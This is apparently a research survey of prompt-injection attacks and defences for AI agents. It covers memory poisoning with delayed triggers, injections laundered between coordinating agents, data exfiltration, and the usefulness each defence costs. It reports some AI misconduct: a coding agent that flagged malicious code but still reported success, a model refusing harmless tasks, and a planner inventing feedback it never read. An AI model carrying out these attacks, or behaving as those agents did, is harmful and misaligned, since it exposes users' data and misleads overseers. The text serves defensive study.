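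A simpler rule would fit this case better. Before each refund, ordinary code could look up the order in the payment record and refuse to pay if a refund already appears there. This check would work even if the attacker had misled the agent, as long as the attacker could not alter the record. But someone would have to anticipate duplicate refunds to write the rule, and similar rules would be harder to write for tasks such as reviewing code or writing a report.

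Refunds sometimes fail, so the rule should refer these cases to a person instead of always refusing them. If the approval request gave only the order, amount and payee, the person could easily repeat the agent's mistake, since all three are correct. The request should also show that the payment record lists the refund as paid, and that the only contrary evidence is a notice in another refund's response.

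## Instructions stored in memory that take effect in a later session

Unlike the refund attack, which has to succeed before the task ends, a delayed-trigger attack can remain in the agent's memory, possibly for weeks, and take effect during an unrelated task.

### Three events on the path through memory

Suppose the planted email contains a false rule about where to send copies of project mail. For the attack to work, three things have to happen:

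1. The assistant reads the email.
2. It writes the rule to memory as a note.
3. In a later session, it recalls the note and acts on it.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore

P(success) = P(read) × P(stored | read) × P(acted on | stored).

A check that reliably stops any one of these events stops the attack. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts published memory defences similarly, by whether they operate when the agent stores a note, when it retrieves one, or just before the note affects a decision.

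Starting a new conversation removes the email from the context but leaves the note, because memory is meant to outlast conversations. The model may also trust the note more than it trusted the email. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the harness puts recalled notes into the system prompt, which models trust more than tool results. A defence that checks only tool results would miss the rule when it returns as a memory.

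### Six defences at four points

Leong ran the most direct test of where to place a check on this path. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to find the company's compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory. The store contains a false rule about forwarding email. The next two sessions contain ordinary requests. In the fourth session, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The harness erases the conversation between sessions but keeps the memory and the document store.

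Leong tested nine open-weight models with no defence and with each of six defences. Leong ran each combination 40 times with the attack and 40 times on a single harmless session, 5,040 runs in total. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent the attacker an email in any session.

| Where the check sits | Defence | Attack success, all nine models | Attack success, seven models with reproducible results |
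|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| User's query | Relevance filter | 88.9% | 100% |
| User's query | Injection classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Injection classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Small language model as judge | 88.9% | 100% |
| System prompt | Added security rules (prompt hardening) | 77.8% | 100% |
| Tools | Removal of the recall tool | 11.1% | 0% |

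Nearly every model did the same thing in all 40 runs, so the rates in the middle column mostly reflect how many models sent the email. A rate of 88.9% means that eight models always sent it and one never did. (The rate with no defence is slightly lower because one run timed out.) Prompt hardening stopped one more model, and removing the recall tool stopped eight of the nine. Leong could not later reproduce the behaviour of the models behind these two exceptions, so the last column is the better guide.

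### Why five of the defences failed

The false rule was in a document, and the two filters checked only queries, so a better filter in the same place would have failed too.

The rule did reach the two document filters, but neither flagged it as an attack, because it resembled a genuine company policy. The classifier, built from only 60 examples, removed nothing in 360 runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge flagged nothing either. A 7-billion-parameter judge also missed the document every time.

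Larger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the malicious document in all 50 trials and never flagged a harmless compliance document. The small judges therefore failed because they were poor detectors, not because of where they were placed. However, Leong tested only one malicious document and ten harmless ones, and did not run the large judges inside an agent. Nobody had revised the malicious document to get past them.

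Prompt hardening added an instruction that the agent never send email to an address the user had not given in the current session. The seven models with reproducible results followed the stored rule anyway. In a separate test, a similar prohibition worked every time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-4.1-mini, so a developer cannot assume that a warning effective on one model will work on another.

Removing the recall tool leaves the agent able to list the names of its notes but not read them, so this defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. It also makes the memory nearly useless. Leong did not measure this loss, because the harmless test task did not require the agent to recall anything.

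### How some models rebuilt the instruction

Without the recall tool, the agent can't read its note, but the malicious document is still in the store. Some models searched the store again, found the false rule and followed it. Leong saw this in three models hosted on Amazon's cloud. Without the tool, the attack still succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI.

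To find out which tools carried the attack, Leong changed the fourth session in several ways on two OpenAI models.

| Change in the fourth session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Recall tool removed | 0% | 74.7% |
| Recall tool and document search removed | 0% | 0% |
| Recall tool kept, but it returns nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Recalled note marked as unvalidated | 100% | 100% |

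Without the recall tool, GPT-5.1 sent the email only after searching the documents again. When the tool was present but returned nothing, the model did not search. A developer may therefore do better to keep the tool and have it return an empty result. However, in another test, Qwen-3-32B, one of the nine open models, searched the store after an empty result. Marking the note as unvalidated had no effect on either model.

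The size of GPT-5.1's drop from 100% to 74.7% is uncertain, because Leong collected the two figures months apart with different settings. In another version of the test, where no session had the recall tool, GPT-5.1 did not search again in any of ten runs.

Leong also tried cleaning each note as the agent recalled it, by removing any email address that wasn't in the user's current message. On three models, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero and kept the recall tool available. An attacker could probably get past the filter by disguising the address, and the filter does not clean the results of document searches.

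### Twenty-nine hosted models

Leong then ran the attack on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no defences in place. Seven sent the attacker an email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven did so less often. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 sent the email in one run of ten, but its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

The other eleven models never sent it, for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to save the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only in a security warning. Three models from OpenAI and Google saved notes without the address. Opus 5 gave no usable result because a content filter ended its sessions early.

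In 40 runs each, the remaining three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually stored the address and did not act on it. Their apparent safety may have been due to the user's request, which asked only for a draft and supplied no project news to put in it. The three models sent only one email of any kind across the 120 runs. Leong therefore changed the final request to include the news and ask the agent to send the message.

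| Model | Attack success when asked for a draft | Attack success when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

Each time, the agent sent the email to the attacker as well as the proper recipient. Whether it did so seemed to depend on what the model had stored. Among the GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku runs, 11 of the 17 that had stored a plain forwarding rule sent the email to the attacker, compared with none of the 23 that had stored a warning, a note asking for verification, or no address. Leong designed this follow-up after seeing the first results. It changed both the news and the request to send, so it cannot separate their effects.

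### Limits of the experiment, and a correction

Several features of the experiment made the attack more likely to succeed. Leong chose the nine open models because an earlier screening had found them vulnerable, and six of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The user asked the agent to save any rules it found. The document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, and most searches returned all three. The tools were simulated, and the drafting tool's reply included an instruction to send the draft. In the formula above, P(read) and P(stored | read) were both effectively 1, so the main experiment tested only whether the agent acted on the note. None of the six defences checked the memory write.

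In more than half of the attacked runs, the agent also searched the document store during one of the two ordinary sessions and saw the false rule again. In those runs, memory may not have been the only reason the attack persisted.

The October 2026 revision also corrects a serious error. In earlier versions, a bug in the memory tool used for the hosted models discarded the rule and saved only its name, so most OpenAI models appeared to store the rule but rarely act on it. GPT-5.1 sent the email in ten of ten runs with the bug fixed, and in none when Leong reintroduced the bug the same day. Leong has also withdrawn an earlier claim that removing the recall tool increased attacks on the two OpenAI models, because that result depended on the same bug. An even earlier test of 21 hosted models found no successful attacks in 210 runs because the malicious document was missing from the store. Errors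 like these can easily make a model look safe, so researchers need to confirm what the agent stored.

### Other attacks on memory

Leong's query filters failed because the attacker's text was in a document, but an attacker may also be one of the agent's users. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents whose users share one memory. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary requests. On average, the agent stored the attacker's records 98.2% of the time, and these records later misled it on 76.8% of another user's requests. In one medical test, the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient.

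This attack arrives in the user's message, but a check there may miss it. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to screen messages, using a prompt written for attacks on hospital records. It caught 131 of 135 attacks on one set of hospital records but none of 135 on a shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 123 of the 135 hospital attacks and 53 of the 135 shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital requests. Giving each user a separate memory would block this route unless the attacker took over someone's account.

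MINJA needs access to the agent, but other attacks need only a web page or an email. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) planted instructions on web pages and then gave the agent 20 unrelated tasks. In a memory that keeps only recent text, new text replaced ordinary injections, but an attack designed to persist remained throughout. It still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of three prompt-based defences, including spotlighting. The form of the agent's notes had a larger effect than these defences. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but about 3–15% when it stored reflections or lessons instead. Yang and colleagues do not consider storing reflections or lessons a valid defence, because an injection that survives can become a lasting rule.

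Das and colleagues tested how long a stored instruction stays dangerous. In their Trojan Hippo attack, an email assistant reads one malicious message and later leaks personal information when the user mentions a subject such as health or tax. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80–100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15–85% of the time on GPT-5-mini. Success did not decline steadily as the number of sessions grew. Das and colleagues adapted the attack to each type of memory and each defence, which Leong did not do.

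These assistants were built for research, but *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tests attacks on two agents that people already use, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The agents ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the results are little evidence about Claude Code running on Anthropic's own models.

| Agent | Stored the malicious rule | Acted on it in a later session |
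|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |

If the second rate covers only runs in which the rule was already in memory, as the definitions suggest, the whole attack would succeed about 55% of the time on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw. The agents stored the rule more often when it arrived as plain text than when it was in a PDF or an image. Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt-based defence, which often reduced storage but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

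With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked information in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the malicious text, but in 70.0% of later sessions. Checking actions only in the first session is therefore not enough, because the check would usually have found nothing to block.

### Checks on the memory write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that the main defence should be applied when the agent writes to memory. An agent writes to memory less often than it reads, and a developer can restrict what it may store without restricting what it may read. The paper recommends narrow rules about what the agent may store, separate treatment for outside content, and later checks of stored notes.

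The check could examine either the note's content or its source. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found that examining the content fails against plain falsehoods. Karunanidhi's own memory system, Aegis, screens each note before storing it. The screen caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. Karunanidhi then added 360 false statements to a memory benchmark, such as a wrong number of playlists on a user's account. The screen refused none of them, since rejecting such a note would require already having the right answer. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but they cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%.

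Das and colleagues tested two defences that check the source instead. They also tested a limit on the length of each note and a rule that labels notes and restricts sending. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that searches past conversations. Usefulness is the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task.

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
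| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after the agent reads untrusted content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each note to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label notes and restrict sending | 0% | 71% |

Storing only the user's messages looks like the best compromise here, but the agent then forgets most of its own suggestions, and text the user has pasted from elsewhere still enters memory. If the agent stores nothing after reading untrusted content, it also can't remember a genuine contact's details from an email. Both defences should stop the attack completely. The remaining 5% may have little to do with memory, since Das and colleagues recorded the same rate for an agent with no memory. The length limit is weaker because an attacker can write a shorter instruction, and it did not reduce attack success on Gemini at all when the memory kept an explicit list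 of notes.

A digital signature can show that a note came through the proper channel. *SMSR* (2026) signs each legitimate write, and in its tests no unsigned note led to a successful attack. But in a delayed-trigger attack, the agent itself writes the note, so the signature is valid. SMSR therefore also has the agent answer several times, each time with different notes left out at random, and takes the majority verdict. In a test where the agent wrote the malicious note, the full system cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. Voting should work best when malicious notes are rare, and it takes more computation.

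If a check misses a bad note, someone has to remove it later, which can be difficult. In Leong's experiment, four of the nine models saved the malicious content under more than one name in nearly every undefended run, so deleting the forwarding rule could still leave the attacker's address in another note.

### Labels that stay with a stored note

If an agent needs to remember outside content, it can store the note with a permanent label recording that the content is untrusted. Das and colleagues' labelling defence follows four rules:

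- A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads untrusted content or recalls an untrusted note.
- It stays untrusted until it ends.
- Every note the agent writes takes the session's current label.
- The agent cannot send anything during an untrusted session.

In the inbox example, the planted email makes the first session untrusted, so the false rule gets an untrusted label. When the assistant recalls that rule weeks later, the new session becomes untrusted too, and the harness blocks the outgoing email. The restriction carries over because a session that recalls the rule is not the clean start that Dongol's theory requires.

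Das and colleagues prove that the attack cannot succeed under these rules, whatever the email contains, and no attack succeeded in their tests. The proof assumes that the labels follow the content everywhere, so it does not cover an agent that moves untrusted content into a note labelled as trusted.

Like other fences, these rules would also block the meeting summary, and the problem may get worse as untrusted notes accumulate. The memory in the table above retrieves eight pieces of past conversation for each user message. If a tenth of the stored pieces were untrusted and retrieval were random, it would return at least one untrusted piece for 57% of messages, which would disable sending for the rest of the session.

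A gentler option is to let untrusted notes compete for retrieval at a disadvantage. Karunanidhi's system scores each note as

score = a × similarity + b × trust,

where similarity measures how closely the note matches the question, and a and b are weights. An untrusted note outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity exceeds b/a times the difference in trust. With the original weights, a lead of 0.175 was enough. The false notes resembled the questions closely and led by 0.32, so the labels had no measurable effect.

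Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted note needed a lead of about 0.54. In a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless, this increased correct answers under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers also came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of them across 120 questions, and only 4% of its answers were correct. Karunanidhi found no weight that solved both problems and suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted notes, which has not been tested.

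All of these methods depend on the label being right, and an agent's own summaries can make it wrong. If the assistant reads an outsider's email and saves the note "project mail needs a copy to this address", the note no longer shows who made the claim. Karunanidhi cites a machine-checked proof by Louck that a defence cannot be sound if it infers a note's authority from its content or from how the agent derived it. An attacker can hide the source by getting the agent to summarise the claim, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting false confirmation elsewhere. Louck proposes permanently recording the note's origin when the agent writes it, and raising its authority only after genuine corroboration.

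*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. The platform records each note's source separately from its text, and a check just before each action uses that record to decide what the note may authorise. Even if the assistant rewords the outsider's rule, the record still shows that it came from the email.

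## Messages passed between agents

Developers often divide a large job among several agents. In one common arrangement, a coordinating agent calls the others as if they were tools. Each of these agents treats the coordinator's message as a user request, does the work and returns an answer. The person who set the task talks only to the coordinator.

If the office assistant worked this way, the coordinator might ask one agent to read the inbox and another to send the summary. If its request to the second agent included text from the planted email, that agent would read the text as part of its user's request.

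### Three protected agents in an unprotected system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this failure with three agents that each run CaMeL, a design in which the planner writes its program without reading outside text. The coordinator agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent, and the messaging agent had tools for Slack and email. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

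This is a simplified version of the coordinator's program:

```
info    = database_agent("Get all the job applicant information.")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", info)
messaging_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The database agent fetched the records and returned them. Neither its planner nor the coordinator's planner saw the contents, and the attack did not change the programs they wrote. The last line of the coordinator's program caused the failure by adding the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, to the request for the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

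The researchers call this boundary laundering. Untrusted data crosses from one agent to another, and the receiving agent treats it as trusted input.

In the experiment, CaMeL ran without its policies on tool calls, but a policy on recipients might not have helped. The attacker's address reached the messaging agent in what appeared to be its user's request, so a rule that accepts addresses from the user would presumably have accepted it.

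### When security composes

The researchers define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results the tools return. An agent or system has control flow integrity if it always follows a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

Although each of the three agents met this definition by following a plan based on its own caller's message, the system as a whole did not, because nothing in the real user's request led to an email.

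*Can CaMeLs Talk?* proves that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two agents in this arrangement and any of their tools returns untrusted data, the system lacks control flow integrity, even if every agent has it. The proof counts other agents as tools and assumes that each agent is flexible. For any tool an agent has, some request must make it call the tool and return the result. For any two tools, some request must make it call one and use the result in a call to the other.

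Suppose agent A has a tool T that returns untrusted data. There are two cases:

- If A can call another agent, B, some request makes A call T and put the result in its message to B. B's plan then depends on untrusted data.
- If A is instead called by a coordinator, C, some request makes C obtain T's result from A and put it in a second message to A. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

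The proof shows that at least one request exposes the system, not that ordinary requests often do. A developer could avoid the problem by restricting the coordinator to a fixed set of messages, but the system could then do much less.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each call to another agent into two parts. The message contains the instruction, and the variables contain anything derived from a tool's output. The last line of the coordinator's program becomes:

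```
messaging_agent(
    message   = "Send the content to the recipient on Slack.",
    variables = {"recipient": "Julie", "content": summary})
```

The messaging agent's planner reads only the message. The planner's program fetches the variables as it runs, so the planner can use the summary without reading it.

A coordinator's planner could still put the summary in the message by mistake, so the interpreter that runs the planner's program blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each value's tags when the value moves to another agent, so a policy on recipients could trace an address back to the database.

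Under these rules, every agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Inserting each agent's plan where its caller uses it produces one plan for the whole system, based only on the user's request. Outside text can still influence which of two prepared requests the coordinator sends. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter detects every dependency, but multi-CaMeL inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking of conditions.

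### Attack success on MultiAgentDojo

To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo by adding a coordinator to each setting and dividing the tools among two to four specialised agents. The office workspace, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. Without CaMeL, the five models they tested completed an average of 71.7% of the harmless tasks, close to their 71.0% on the original benchmark.

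They then ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of which involved boundary laundering. In one task, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites over Slack. The coordinator copied text from a page into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to someone else. These cases show that boundary laundering can happen in ordinary tasks, and multi-CaMeL stopped it every time.

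The small gap is poor evidence that boundary laundering is rare in practice. MultiAgentDojo reuses AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which nobody designed to pass from one agent to another. An attacker who knew the system could target tasks in which the coordinator copies outside text into a request. The risk also depends on how often a system's tasks require such copying, which will differ between systems.

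For each model, the 0.0% result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%, even against these fixed attacks, so it does not rule out successful attacks on multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the attacks without CaMeL, so its results cannot be used to measure how much either version of CaMeL helps. Without policies, multi-CaMeL also does not stop a false address or amount that leaves the plan unchanged.

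### The cost by model

The researchers measured usefulness on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for a coordinator and four specialised agents. Each cell shows the share of harmless tasks completed without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% → 84.4% | 88.4% → 67.0% → 67.9% |
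| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% | 87.5% → 82.1% → 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% | 81.2% → 64.3% → 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% | 75.9% → 55.4% → 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% | 64.3% → 20.5% → 26.8% |

Fable 5 refused 52 harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test, and its figures exclude them. With those tasks included, its completion rates were 69.1%, 53.6% and 52.6%.

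Compared with using no CaMeL, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score on MultiAgentDojo by about 21 percentage points and Fable 5's score on AssetOpsBench by about 20. The paper's abstract describes the loss as modest for the strongest models. That description is fair for the added loss when moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL, but less so for the total.

Most failures occurred because the planner committed to a program before seeing any results. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for a nearby period instead. The coordinator had already written its program, which used the wrong data without detecting the substitution.

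A system may complete a task without producing anything useful. In one multi-CaMeL run of the website task, the planner couldn't read either site, so it made up the feedback in advance, including praise for one site's "clean design". The run did block the attack, and the researchers present it as a success.

### How injections spread and gain permissions

Earlier attacks exploited the trust between agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) targeted the status reports that agents send one another. They tested three open-source systems running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. A malicious web page made these systems run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, while ordinary injections succeeded at most 1% of the time.

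Those models are now old, but the failures were only partly due to individual agents accepting harmful instructions. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but still reported success to the coordinator, which then told the agent to run the code.

An attacker can also use an injection to get data they have no permission to read. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a coordinator with a database agent and an email agent. Only privileged users could query a private table of employees' social security numbers. The attacker planted an injection in a public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the private table with that user's permissions, and the coordinator had the email agent send the numbers to the attacker.

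When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, a successful leak took an average of 7–9 user queries with GPT-4.1-mini, 14–20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34–56 with GPT-4.1, depending on the database's size. Under the same conditions, no attack succeeded against o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

A stronger coordinator did not make up for weaker models below it. With Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, a leak took 6–16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the injection in a way that hid its purpose, so the text that reached Sonnet 4 showed no sign of an attack. With the roles reversed, the attack never succeeded in most conditions, and in the rest a leak took at least 84 queries.

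Running CaMeL in each agent should block this attack, because the database agent's planner never reads the injection and so cannot add a query to the private table. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the attack never succeeded in five trials, which are too few to establish a success rate. Protecting each agent separately can therefore stop an attack that must take over an agent that reads outside text directly, but still leave the agents that receive that agent's output exposed.

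False conclusions also spread easily between agents. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the original source. Five aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) found that letting agents discuss a case before deciding did not reliably fix the problem in two medical multi-agent systems.

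### Screening messages between agents

Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor or filter on every message between agents. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters at six points in a system with a planner, several workers and a model that combined their answers. Each filter compared every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocked the text if any sentence was too similar to one of them.

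The filter on the planner's requests to workers blocked very little. The filter on workers' answers blocked more, but the amount varied by model. Against one attack on the workers' messages, it blocked all 30 runs on Qwen3-4B but only 11 of 30 on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the filters, that attack had succeeded in two of 30 runs on each model, and it still succeeded in two on Llama with them. The filters made almost no difference against reworded attacks, which succeeded 57–67% of the time with or without them.

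In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, using models from 2024. For each type of attack, they report the highest success rate among three models.

| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the system prompt only | 43% | 31% |
| Sanitiser at every agent's boundary | 9.5% | 31% |
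| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| All four defences | 4.6% | 1.2% |

The full set also includes limits on each agent's tools and a detector for unusual patterns of messages. The sanitiser did nothing to stop attacks between agents, even though it checked their messages.

The low rate for signed messages is weak evidence that signatures stop boundary laundering. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text cannot forge a signature, but an agent misled by that text would sign its own message. In the job-applicant case, the coordinator would have signed the harmful request. The record of origin could help if the receiving agent used it to decide what to trust. Paul and Nandy also used a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that adaptive attacks may succeed more often.

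Checking the original source worked better against false conclusions. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* reports that the aggregators' error rate fell to zero when they received the source, although the workers were misled as often as before. This check requires a source that the attacker hasn't altered, and the agent that does it must read more text from outside.

### Systems with no agent in charge

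Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies to a hierarchy in which each agent has one caller and the user is at the top. Agents working as peers may instead send messages in both directions, post to a shared queue or edit the same files. If no agent acts as another's user, it is unclear which messages a planner may treat as instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* suggests that information should never become more trusted merely by moving between agents, but nobody has yet turned this principle into a proven design for peers.

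In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how ideas spread among agents by giving one member of a six-agent coding team an idea to promote. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not to those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as enthusiasm for whale conservation, spread more easily.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting. An agent with an instruction saved in the file that defines its goals passed it on in 55% of meetings. If the chance of passing on an instruction is p and each affected agent meets k others, it will affect an average of pk new agents. The spread grows when

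pk > 1.

If an agent carrying an instruction has a 55% chance of passing it on at each meeting, two meetings per agent would be enough for the instruction to keep spreading. This assumes that every agent is equally susceptible and that none of the agents a carrier meets already has the instruction.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk of instructions spreading between agents is real but currently limited. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop instructions that could overcome it. In a simulated social network, they found no instruction that spread through posts alone. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. Because they planted the instruction directly in an agent's prompt, their results don't show how often an injection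 in a web page or email would start such spread.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents may be able to coordinate in ways that look harmless even to someone who can read every message. They deliberately include threats that have not yet been widely observed, so the warning is more a reason for research than a measure of current risk. If they are right, a filter on messages between agents could miss an attack no matter how good its detector was.

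An agent cannot rely on another company's agent to label text honestly. A user's assistant negotiating with a seller's agent could treat everything that agent sends as untrusted data, but its planner would then have to prepare for every useful request before the negotiation began.

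## What each defence costs in usefulness

A defence can make some tasks impossible. For example, a planner that never reads incoming messages is hard to attack, but it can't negotiate. Such losses probably explain why the defences with the strongest guarantees are not the most widely used. A defence may also block legitimate text or actions. It takes extra time and computation, and someone has to write its rules and respond when it needs human input.

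### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a modest loss for such strong protection. Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67%, and other researchers have measured much larger losses.

*SecureClaw* (2026), the paper on a competing defence, ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, and CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, and four of the models completed fewer harmless tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence.

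The choice of planner model probably explains part of the difference. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, running CaMeL in each agent lowered Claude Fable 5's score on MultiAgentDojo's harmless tasks by about 7 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 40. Those tests used no policies on tool calls, so the losses came from planning alone.

Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 runs on each of two models. They also cite TypeGuard, a separate system with similar rules, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A better planner can fix failures caused by bad plans, but the agent still can't complete tasks that the policies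 forbid.

### Tasks that resist planning in advance

AgentDojo favours designs that plan first. Its bill-paying task takes two calls, one to read the file and one to send the money, and an agent can work out both from the request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan partway through.

The benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, which average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and depends on at least one helpful instruction in outside text.

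In some of these tasks, the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, a bank responds to a payment above $500 by emailing a verification code, which the agent has to fetch and enter. In others, the user asks the agent to follow someone else's instructions, such as a colleague's email about updating a software repository. A planner could write a branch for the verification code if the bank's documentation mentions it, but it can't prepare for the colleague's instructions because it isn't allowed to read them.

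These are some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
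| Progent (limits actions) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3. This is largely because Li and colleagues included only tasks that require replanning. The result shows that CaMeL can't do such tasks, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL would normally resolve a refused call by asking.

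Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the most practical of the defences. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded. But Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from, completed only 10% of the tasks with no defence. Resistance to injections can't explain a gain that large on harmless tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the security training reduced the model's usefulness.

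### Agents that operate a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted a CaMeL-based agent to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, although isolation seems a poor fit for agents that decide where to click by looking at the screen. The planner writes a long program in advance. At each stage, the program has a reader describe the screen, checks the description against what the planner expected, and only then clicks or types. The planner's system prompt explains how to handle common obstacles such as cookie banners. With these additions, the agent completed 25 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, up from 4.

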